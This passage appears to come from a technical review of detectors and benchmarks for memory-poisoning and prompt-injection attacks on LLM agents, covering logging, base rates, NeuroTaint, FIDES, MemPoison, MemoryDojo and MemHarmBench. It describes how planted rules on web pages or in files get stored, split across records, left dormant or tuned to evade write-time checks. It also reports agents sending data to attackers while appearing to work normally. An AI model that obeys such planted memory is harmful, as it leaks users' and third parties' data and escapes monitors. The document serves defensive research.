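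The setup of the trials makes these results less surprising. In the 289 cases, the agent was meant to have no other way to learn the attacker's address. In the 57 cases, it had no memory tool to call. Leong acknowledges that the first result is "close to analytic", meaning it nearly follows from the definitions. The trials still confirm that real agents and logging software behave as the argument requires.

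The 289 successes don't rule out rare exceptions, because they came from only 87 distinct scenarios, and repeats of one scenario tend to have the same outcome. Earlier versions of the paper said that some groups of trials showed an exception rate of at most 10 percent. Leong withdrew that claim after counting scenarios instead of trials, which gave upper limits of 10 to 35 percent for the separate groups.

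### A withdrawn explanation

Leong also withdrew a suggestion from earlier versions that agents with a planted rule already in their context retrieved so little because they saw no need to look it up. The memory in those tests had never contained the rule, so the agents couldn't have retrieved it.

A new experiment put the rule in the context in every trial and varied only whether it was also in memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 each retrieved the rule in all 108 trials when it was in memory and in none of the 108 when it wasn't. So a copy in the context did not stop either model from searching. However, the prompts told the agents to consult their memory, and agents without that instruction might search less.

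The log leaves a gap in the GPT-4.1 result because it recorded the order of the tool calls but not which ones belonged to the same response. A model can request several calls in one response, before it receives any of their results. GPT-4.1 grouped at least some calls this way in 140 of its 324 sessions, so a retrieval listed before an email might have returned too late to influence the email. Leong could not tell from the saved records which sessions this affected.

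Another withdrawn result concerned how well the classifier worked on newer models, based on 405 attack sessions and 560 other sessions. Leong could not find the stored data or the program that had produced the figures.

### The same trace in ordinary work

A retrieval before an email is normal for an agent that uses its memory properly. If a user asks the agent to remind the team of a deadline, the agent looks up the deadline and sends the reminder, which leaves the same two log entries as the attack.

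Leong ran 13 models through 4,160 harmless sessions to measure how often the classifier wrongly flags them. It flagged 24.7 percent of sessions when the instructions left memory use optional and 57.6 percent when they required the agent to check its memory. Although the classifier had 19 inputs, on these sessions it flagged every one with a retrieval before an email and no others.

The false positive rate also depends on the model and on how its memory works. Some models nearly always checked their memory before sending an email, and their rate was 76 to 100 percent. GPT-4.1 never did so when it had to request a stored fact by name, but when it could search by meaning, it searched before emailing in 33 of 40 harmless sessions. An operator could therefore go from almost no false alarms to many just by changing the memory tool.

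The trace also doesn't show whether an attack worked. In one comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini retrieved the planted rule in all 20 of their sessions but then emailed only the legitimate recipient. An alarm in those sessions would usefully alert an operator to the poisoned memory, but the action it flagged would be harmless.

Leong first recommended using the classifier as a filter, then checking whether the recipient was outside the organisation. This combination worked in the first tests because all the harmless emails went to colleagues. When the user's task was to write to a client, a supplier or an auditor, the recipient check necessarily flagged all 129 completed emails. Requiring both checks to flag an email still caught 58 of them (45 percent), and Leong withdrew the recommendation. The filter would be close to useless for a purchasing agent, which writes to suppliers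 all day.

### One attack in a hundred sessions

A false positive rate of 24.7 percent may sound manageable for a detector that catches 98 percent of attacks, but not if attacks are rare. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 sessions and 1 percent of them contain a successful attack:

- The detector catches 98 of the 100 attacks.
- It also flags 24.7 percent of the 9,900 legitimate sessions, or about 2,445.
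- Of the 2,543 alarms in total, 98 are real, which is 3.85 percent.

An investigator would have to go through about 25 false alarms for each real attack. The general formula for precision is

TPR · *π* / (TPR · *π* + FPR · (1 − *π*))

where TPR (the true positive rate) is another name for recall, FPR is the false positive rate and *π* is the share of sessions that contain an attack. The table, based on Leong's calculations, keeps TPR at 98 percent.

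| False positive rate | 1 attack in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57.6% | 0.17% | 1.7% | 15.9% |
| 24.7% | 0.40% | 3.9% | 30.6% |
| 1% | 8.9% | 49.8% | 91.6% |

If one case in a hundred were an attack, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 percent before half the alarms were real. Catching the 2 percent of attacks that are missed would hardly change that share, since it would add only two real alarms to every 98.

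An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.98/0.247, or about four. If an investigator already had good reason to suspect a session and put the odds of an attack at even, the alarm would raise the probability to about 80 percent. But an alarm is nearly useless as the only reason to open an investigation.

The 98 percent catch rate and the false positive rates come from different tests on mostly different models, so 3.85 percent is an illustration rather than a forecast for any particular agent. The catch rate assumes that every attack uses a logged retrieval, so attacks through silent memory would lower it without reducing false alarms.

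### Logging retrieval as its own event

The missing retrieval is fairly easy to fix. Software that searches memory on the model's behalf can log the search, even though the model never called a tool. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for monitoring software, records each operation as a *span*, an entry with a start time, an end time and other details. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.40 of its conventions for generative AI added a separate span for retrieval. The conventions may still change, since in April 2026 OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* still listed the span for a model call as "Development".

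A retrieval span would close the gap between the 39 attacks and the 57, because it would record retrievals that are now silent. Standard tool names would also help. Leong's classifier looked for particular tool names, and it caught none of 38 successful attacks when the memory tool had a different name. After Leong gave it a mapping between the names, it caught 33.

Logging the retrieval does not reduce false alarms and could easily increase them. If the software searches memory before every reply, every email will follow a retrieval. A detector that looks for an email sent after a retrieval would then flag every session with an email, whether or not it contained an attack.

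A defender also needs to know which entries each search returned and what they contained, because the order of two events doesn't show that one influenced the other. In 12 of 40 successful attacks where the planted rule was already in the context, the agent looked up unrelated facts before sending the email. The log looked just like that of an agent that had retrieved the rule.

The software must also record what the agent writes to memory. Leong flagged sessions in which the agent saved something before sending an email, and this caught 24 of 28 attacks that had left no retrieval in the log. The original log had only the names of the operations, so Leong reran the test and recorded the saved text as well. All 37 flagged attacks had stored the attacker's content, but the rule also flagged 22 of 33 harmless sessions. When the software both wrote and read memory without logging it, neither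 rule caught any of 53 attacks.

For Thursday's email, a useful log would identify the note that the search returned, the exact version of its text, and the model call that received the note and then requested the email. The note's record would have to link back to Monday's session and the supplier's page, and still label the page as tool output. An investigator would need this log to know which text to remove in the causal tests described earlier.

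Such a log would contain much of what the user and their suppliers had written, so the operator would have to protect it as carefully as the memory itself.

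## What do the benchmarks measure, and what do their scores mean?

Even with a complete log, someone has to label the test cases before we can tell whether a detector's alarms were correct, and the labels differ between benchmarks. A label can record whether untrusted content reached the action, whether the action was unsafe, or whether an attacker achieved their goal. A detector can do well on one kind of label and badly on another.

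### One email, three labels

Thursday's email with the order record could have come about in several ways:

| What happened | Untrusted content reached the action | Unsafe action | Attacker's goal met |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier really moved its claims desk, and the agent used the new address from the page | Yes | No | No |
| A thief put the address on the page and received the record | Yes | Yes | Yes |
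| A thief put the address on the page, but the email bounced | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent picked the wrong contact by itself, without having read the page | No | Yes | No |
| A thief phoned the user, who typed the address into the request | No | Yes | Yes |

An operator who only wants to prevent theft would consider an alarm in the top row a false positive, but a benchmark for propagation would count the lack of an alarm there as a miss.

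TaintBench, which Cai and colleagues built for NeuroTaint, labels data propagation. In one of its real cases, a stored financial forecast later appears in an operations report that the user had requested. The user may well have wanted the forecast in it.

In one test, the same researchers asked models about safety but scored their answers against the propagation labels. Each model reviewed NeuroTaint's 203 alarms and judged only whether each action was unsafe, so it lost marks for correctly calling a harmless flow safe. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked 179 of the 187 real flows, and GPT-4.1 mini blocked 126. Neither blocked any of the 16 false alarms. The researchers also told the models to treat test markers as unsafe and topical overlap as safe. Both are categories in the benchmark, so the scores partly measure how well each model applied those hints.

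### What TaintBench contains

TaintBench has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 open-source agent frameworks. The frameworks include single agents, teams of agents, browser agents and memory systems such as Mem0 and Letta. Cai and colleagues wrote a common set of templates and adapted them to each framework's own tools. In 200 scenarios, untrusted content is meant to reach or influence a sink. The other 200 are controls:

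| Type of control | Scenarios | NeuroTaint's false alarms | FIDES's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source and a sink both appear, but nothing passes between them | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| Clean scenario | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| The action shares a topic with the source | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| The model could know the content from training | 6 | 1 | 3 |

The hardest controls, those with a shared topic, are unevenly spread across the frameworks. NeuroTaint wrongly flagged every one of them but raised no false alarms on nine frameworks, so those nine can't contain any. Its perfect precision on those nine is weak evidence of its accuracy, because they tested it only on easier controls.

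The labels come from the design of each scenario, so they describe what the scenario is supposed to make happen, which may differ from what the agent did in a particular run. Two of the researchers independently reviewed all 400 templates and a selection of recorded runs. They fixed the labels before comparing any detectors, which kept them from adjusting labels to suit a result.

Each scenario ran five times, and a detection counted if the detector raised an alarm in at least three runs. Voting makes the results more stable, but it also makes a fairly reliable detector look better than it would in use, where an operator sees each session only once. If a detector caught a flow in 80 percent of independent runs, the vote would count a detection 94 percent of the time. A false alarm rate of 20 percent per run would fall to 6 percent after voting.

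### Why NeuroTaint beat FIDES

Cai and colleagues compared NeuroTaint with FIDES, Microsoft's labelling system. The bottom row of the table shows the score a program would get by always raising an alarm.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| FIDES | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 |
| Alarm on everything | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.667 |

FIDES raised an alarm in 108 of the 200 real cases and 106 of the 200 controls, so its alarms provided almost no evidence of propagation.

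Part of this poor result may come from how the researchers connected FIDES to the frameworks. On four of them (Google ADK, AgentScope, browser-use and Skyvern), it never raised an alarm, correct or false. Those four account for 40 of its 92 misses. On each of 12 others, it flagged eight of the ten controls. A rule that looks for a path from a source to a sink should have found some paths on the first four frameworks too. The paper doesn't explain why FIDES raised no alarms there, but it may not have recognised those frameworks' tools.

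Leaving out those four frameworks raises FIDES's recall to 0.675 (108/160) and its F1 to 0.58. NeuroTaint still leads by a large margin, with an F1 of 0.93 on the same 16 frameworks.

A bigger problem is that FIDES was built to block flows from untrusted sources regardless of their content. Of its 106 false alarms, 94 were in scenarios where a source and a sink merely appeared in the same run. Blocking such an action is somewhat inconvenient for the user, but the rule is designed to do this.

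Cai and colleagues describe their baseline as source and sink labels with a policy on tool calls. They don't mention the variables in which FIDES hides untrusted text from the planner. Even if the baseline had included them, TaintBench's scoring could not have credited them, because a scenario would still have been labelled positive if hiding the text had prevented the flow, and the absence of an alarm would have counted as a miss.

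The same people designed NeuroTaint and TaintBench, the benchmark used to test it. TaintBench's types of real propagation correspond to NeuroTaint's stages, and 15 of its cases are built around the kind of token that NeuroTaint plants. This overlap doesn't make the result wrong, but it limits the result to the modest claim that, on a benchmark with many coincidences, comparing content and testing influence distinguishes real flows from coincidences better than a path rule does.

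### When the agent doesn't take the bait

The main test used GPT-4.1 mini as the agent. Cai and colleagues also tried three stronger models:

| Agent's model | NeuroTaint precision | NeuroTaint recall | FIDES recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.540 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.920 | 0.905 | 0.489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.884 | 0.521 | 0.279 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.889 | 0.547 | 0.295 |

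With Opus, NeuroTaint seems to miss almost half of the real cases. But Opus sometimes refused to carry out the attack, and those scenarios kept their positive labels. The reported recall is roughly

reported recall = *p* · *r*

where *p* is the share of scenarios in which propagation really happened and *r* is the share of those that NeuroTaint caught. If *r* stayed at 0.935, then *p* was about 0.59, and the whole drop came from Opus declining to cooperate. If propagation happened every time, *r* was only 0.547. The paper doesn't report *p*, so the scores can't show whether a stronger agent makes detection harder.

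Labelling each run after it happens could fix this. Someone would have to inspect the runs or rerun the agent without the source, and rerunning has the difficulties of causal testing described earlier.

The figures for the three stronger models also fit a total of 190 positive scenarios, not 200. Leaving out one framework would give 190, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The choice of agent can also distort tests of defences. Ouyang and Hou tested MemLineage on six AgentDojo cases. The attack succeeded only once against an undefended agent with the default setup, but all six times against one set up to trust its tools' output.

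### Two tests on which the detectors tie

NeuroTaint's advantage disappears on two older benchmarks, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. InjecAgent puts malicious instructions into the output of an agent's tools, and ToolEmu uses a language model to simulate risky tools. Both label unsafe actions.

| Benchmark | NeuroTaint F1 | FIDES F1 |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, base version | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| InjecAgent, enhanced version | 1.000 | 0.999 |
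| ToolEmu, 79 injection-like cases | 0.760 | 0.760 |

Both detectors had perfect precision on InjecAgent. That would be easy to achieve if nearly every scored case were unsafe, and the paper doesn't report how many cases were safe. On ToolEmu, the reported precision and recall correspond to 38 correct alarms, 23 false alarms and one miss for each detector. Some of the 23 may have correctly detected propagation, because untrusted content can reach a sink without making the action unsafe.

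The tie suggests that these tests rarely require a detector to look beyond the path from source to sink. TaintBench's 140 controls with both a source and a sink separate the two systems. An operator choosing between them would need to know how often both are present in their own agent's work. They normally would be for a purchasing agent that reads web pages and writes emails all day.

### Why AgentDojo can't test persistence

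AgentDojo checks whether an agent completes a user's task and whether an injected instruction succeeds, all within one session. Because the benchmark has no persistent memory, a defence that lost every label at the end of a session could still get a perfect score.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) turns AgentDojo's tasks into a memory test by joining them into sequences, with a fresh context for each task but a shared memory. Changes to mailboxes, calendars and accounts carry over between tasks, so the researchers replayed each sequence to make sure that no earlier task made a later one impossible. They also gave the attacker a goal that software could check in every later session.

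A test of persistence must also follow the attack through storage, retrieval and later effect, as Xie and colleagues did. According to *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026), none of InjecAgent, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench scores the memory write, the retained content and the later action separately. Agent Security Bench does include a memory-poisoning attack.

### Three tests with a memory

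Three benchmarks from the second half of 2026 separate at least some of these events. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, July 2026) focuses on defences that check memories before storing them. *MemoryDojo* (November 2026) compares memory systems. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) examines whether an agent can serve an attacker while appearing to do its job normally.

| | MemPoison | MemoryDojo | MemHarmBench |
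|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,227 cases | 155 sequences of 3 to 60 tasks | 288 cases |
| How the attack arrives | As a message from the user, a tool or another agent | In one tool result | In an imported file or a colleague's instruction |
| Later test | One short text answer | Ordinary tasks with tools | One business document or decision |
| What counts as success | The answer matches the attacker's version | The agent carries out the attacker's goal | The result contains the attacker's chosen value |
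| Defences tested | 12 | None | None |

Each benchmark sets or measures the rates of storage, retrieval and later effect differently, so their headline percentages can't be ranked against one another.

### Getting into memory

MemPoison's undefended agents store every message by design, so their storage rate is always 100 percent. In MemoryDojo, storage depends on how the memory system processes a record of the whole session. With the researchers' basic attack text, four of the five systems stored at least part of the attacker's message in about 98 percent of runs. Mem0, which uses a model to extract facts, did so in 61 percent.

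MemHarmBench makes storage easier than ordinary browsing would. The user asks the agent to adopt a workflow convention that contains the attack. In the supplier example, this would be like telling the agent to adopt whatever ordering rules it finds on the supplier's website. If the agent doesn't store the convention, it gets one follow-up prompt. Storage rates for attacks in imported files were between 75 and 92 percent, but those figures don't predict how often an agent would store an attack after merely reading a page.

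MemHarmBench's main attack success rate also excludes cases where the agent stored nothing. The last column below includes them by showing successful attacks as a share of all attempts with an imported file.

| Agent and model | Rule stored | Attack succeeded, if stored | Attack succeeded, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5 | 83.3% | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.0% | 76.4% | 57.3% |
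| Claude Code, GPT-5 | 91.7% | 62.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3% | 59.4% | 49.5% |

OpenClaw with Gemini has the highest rate among stored rules, but OpenClaw with GPT-5 has the highest rate overall. The last column could be slightly too low because the main study didn't run the second session when the first had stored nothing.

In 55.7 percent of the cases with a stored rule, the agent used the attacker's value, completed the requested document and showed no odd behaviour such as looping. A monitor that checks for failed tasks or erratic runs would have missed these cases. GPT-5, one of the two models tested, also judged all the outcomes.

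Attacks can harm people other than the user. Wang and colleagues found that once the rule was in memory, attacks on outside parties, such as changing a record about them, succeeded 80 percent of the time on OpenClaw and 64 percent on Claude Code. In the supplier example, the stolen record belongs to a customer who never used the agent.

### Coming back and taking effect

MemoryDojo gives the clearest view of the later stages. The table shows results for agents running on GPT-5.6-Luna, on sequences of tasks that were all of one kind, such as banking. Another model had repeatedly revised the attack text to suit each memory system, using separate practice tasks.

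| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on, if retrieved | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 30.6% | 30.4% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 64.1% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 29.3% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 32.1% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

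Graphiti stored the attack every time but retrieved it in under a third of later tasks. It saves the full text of a session, but its search returns short facts extracted from that text, and the extraction can leave the attack out. A test that checked only whether the attack was stored would have ranked Graphiti the most vulnerable of the five, although it had the fewest affected tasks.

In the last two columns, the share of tasks is useful for estimating total damage, but the share of runs matters more if even one wrong payment is too many.

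Revising the attack text raised the share of affected tasks by 2 to 31 percentage points. For Letta, most of the increase came after retrieval. The agent acted on 24 percent of retrieved attacks with the original text and 64 percent with the revised text. Researchers who tested only the original text would have underestimated the risk on Letta by a factor of three.

The model affects the score as much as the memory system does. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta retrieved the attack in every later task, but the agent acted on it in only 15 percent of them. With GPT-5.4-mini, Memora became the most vulnerable system, at 49 percent of later tasks, and Graphiti fell to 0.3 percent. A score for "Letta" or "Graphiti" therefore applies to one combination of memory system, settings and model.

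### What the write-time defences stopped

MemPoison sorts attacks into three levels. A direct attack puts a false statement in one record. A split attack spreads the statement over several records that each look harmless alone. A dormant attack stores a rule that applies only in a particular situation, such as when the agent prepares a monthly report. Gao and colleagues tested ten models on these attacks and measured how often the agent's answer matched the attacker's version.

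| Defence | All attacks | Direct | Split | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Lower ranking for less trusted sources | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Prompt Guard | 27.7% | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% |
| Check for conflicts with existing memories | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model as judge | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Conflict check, novelty filter and source ranking | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

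The researchers conclude that checks made when an agent writes to memory have a structural blind spot for split and dormant attacks. Their argument is good for split attacks, because each check covers only one fragment, but weaker for dormant ones. The judge reduced successful dormant attacks by 75 percent, about the same as its 73 percent reduction for direct attacks. Many dormant rules already look suspicious when the agent stores them, such as a rule to send a blind copy of every monthly report to an unknown address.

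The success of split attacks also depends on the search settings. The agent in the main test received only three memories per question, so a three-part attack had to fill all three places. Under the write-time defences, 39 percent of split attacks were stored in memory but not retrieved in full. When Gao and colleagues let the agent retrieve more memories, with no defence in place, split attacks succeeded more often. An agent that loads its whole memory could be much more exposed to them than these scores suggest.

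With the defences in place, the agents still answered about 94 percent of clean questions correctly, but this score doesn't show whether the defences accept legitimate updates. The questions required only the original memories, and clean runs contained no later updates, so a defence could refuse every update and keep the same score. Gao and colleagues separately tested refusing every update, using questions that depended on a legitimate one. This cut successful attacks to 3.7 percent, but the agents answered only 2.2 percent of those questions correctly.

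The conflict check shows why this matters. It gives each proposed memory a risk score:

*r* = min(1, 0.45*a* + 0.35*s* + 0.20*u*)

Here *a* is the overlap in wording with an existing trusted memory, *s* indicates a changed detail such as an email address, and *u* indicates a word such as "update" or "replace". The check rejects a memory when *r* is above 0.58. If the agent has already stored the supplier's old address and reads an update with a new one, *s* and *u* may both be 1. The score is then 0.55 without any overlap, and an overlap of 7 percent is enough to reject the update. The check would therefore reject the supplier's genuine announcement as well as the thief's.

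How the researchers chose the cases also affects the rates. Human reviewers rejected many direct attacks, often because they were too explicit or too easy to detect at write time. They also removed split attacks whose parts didn't reliably produce the intended error. This selection makes the test demanding, but it also means the 62.6 percent success rate applies only to the selected attacks and not to attacks an agent would meet on the web.

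MemPoison's scoring is simple and repeatable. A program compares the words in each answer with the correct and poisoned versions, and counts the answer as poisoned if it clearly matches the poisoned one. In a sample of 800 answers, the program agreed with human annotators on 98 percent of those they considered clearly clean or clearly poisoned. But it counted 63 answers as poisoned that the annotators considered ambiguous, compared with 193 that the annotators also considered poisoned. The score may therefore include some answers that are not clearly corrupted. No agent in MemPoison sends an email or makes a payment, so a poisoned answer is at most a sign of what the agent might do.

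### How the final request changes the result

A later session must also include a request that gives the attack an opportunity. Leong planted a rule about copying emails to an outside address and tested 29 hosted models, running each 10 or 40 times. In the final session, the user asked for a draft. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never sent data to the attacker in 40 runs each, which looks like strong resistance.

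But the original zeros resulted more from the request than from these models, which had hardly sent any email because nobody had asked them to. When Leong supplied the content and asked them to send it, GPT-5.4 sent data to the attacker in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in 5 of 20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 of 20.

In an earlier version of the experiment, the malicious document was missing from the collection that the agent searched, so the attack couldn't start and every model looked safe. In Leong's main test of defences, by contrast, the malicious documents were too easy to retrieve. The collection held only three documents, two of them malicious, and most searches returned all three. A real company would have far more harmless documents, so searches would be less likely to return the malicious ones.

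### What the tests leave out

None of these benchmarks tests a detector against an attacker who has studied it. MemoryDojo's attacks adapt to the memory system, but the benchmark includes no defences, which Yang and colleagues leave to future work. MemPoison tests 12 defences against a fixed set of cases, and TaintBench uses fixed templates. MemoryDojo found that revising the text made attacks succeed more often, which is a reason to think that scores against fixed attacks overstate how well defences work.

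Few of the tests include long ordinary use, though it can change how systems rank. MemHarmBench's longest gap between storing a rule and testing it is four unrelated sessions. Over that gap, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 35 to 30 percent with GPT-5 and from 25 to 20 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. MemoryDojo runs up to 60 tasks in a sequence, and one set of runs adds about 50 harmless conversations to the memory before the attack arrives. Without this history, Letta was the most affected system on mixed tasks. With it, Letta retrieved the attack in 8 percent of later tasks, down from 56 percent, and never acted on it, while Memora was still affected at least once in 45 percent of runs. Even these runs are far shorter than a year of daily use, in which an agent might merge and rewrite its memories many times.

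Attacks are also unrealistically common in these benchmarks. Half of TaintBench's scenarios involve propagation, and nearly every run in MemoryDojo and MemHarmBench contains an attack. This is efficient for studying attacks, but a much larger share of alarms would be false when attacks are rare, as calculated earlier.

TaintBench, MemHarmBench and MemoryDojo also didn't test the strongest models available by December 2026. TaintBench's main result comes from GPT-4.1 mini, and MemHarmBench's comes from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. MemoryDojo used a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna. Newer models may refuse more attacks, but they may also follow stored rules more faithfully, and the existing scores don't show which effect is larger.

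Many of the cases are variants of one another too. MemHarmBench builds its 288 cases from 24 templates and runs each case three times per configuration. Its confidence intervals treat the runs as independent, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so the intervals are too narrow. MemPoison's cases come from 100 basic situations. When Gao and colleagues gave each family of related cases equal weight, the undefended rate rose from 62.6 to 65.3 percent, and the combined defence still had the lowest rate.

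All the scores in this section come from the teams that built the tests. Their results agree on general points, such as the gap between storing an attack and acting on it. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't replace having a second team run the same cases. Small faults in test software can also change the scores a great deal. Leong, for example, had to replace earlier results after finding a bug in the memory tool that had made hosted models look less vulnerable than they were.
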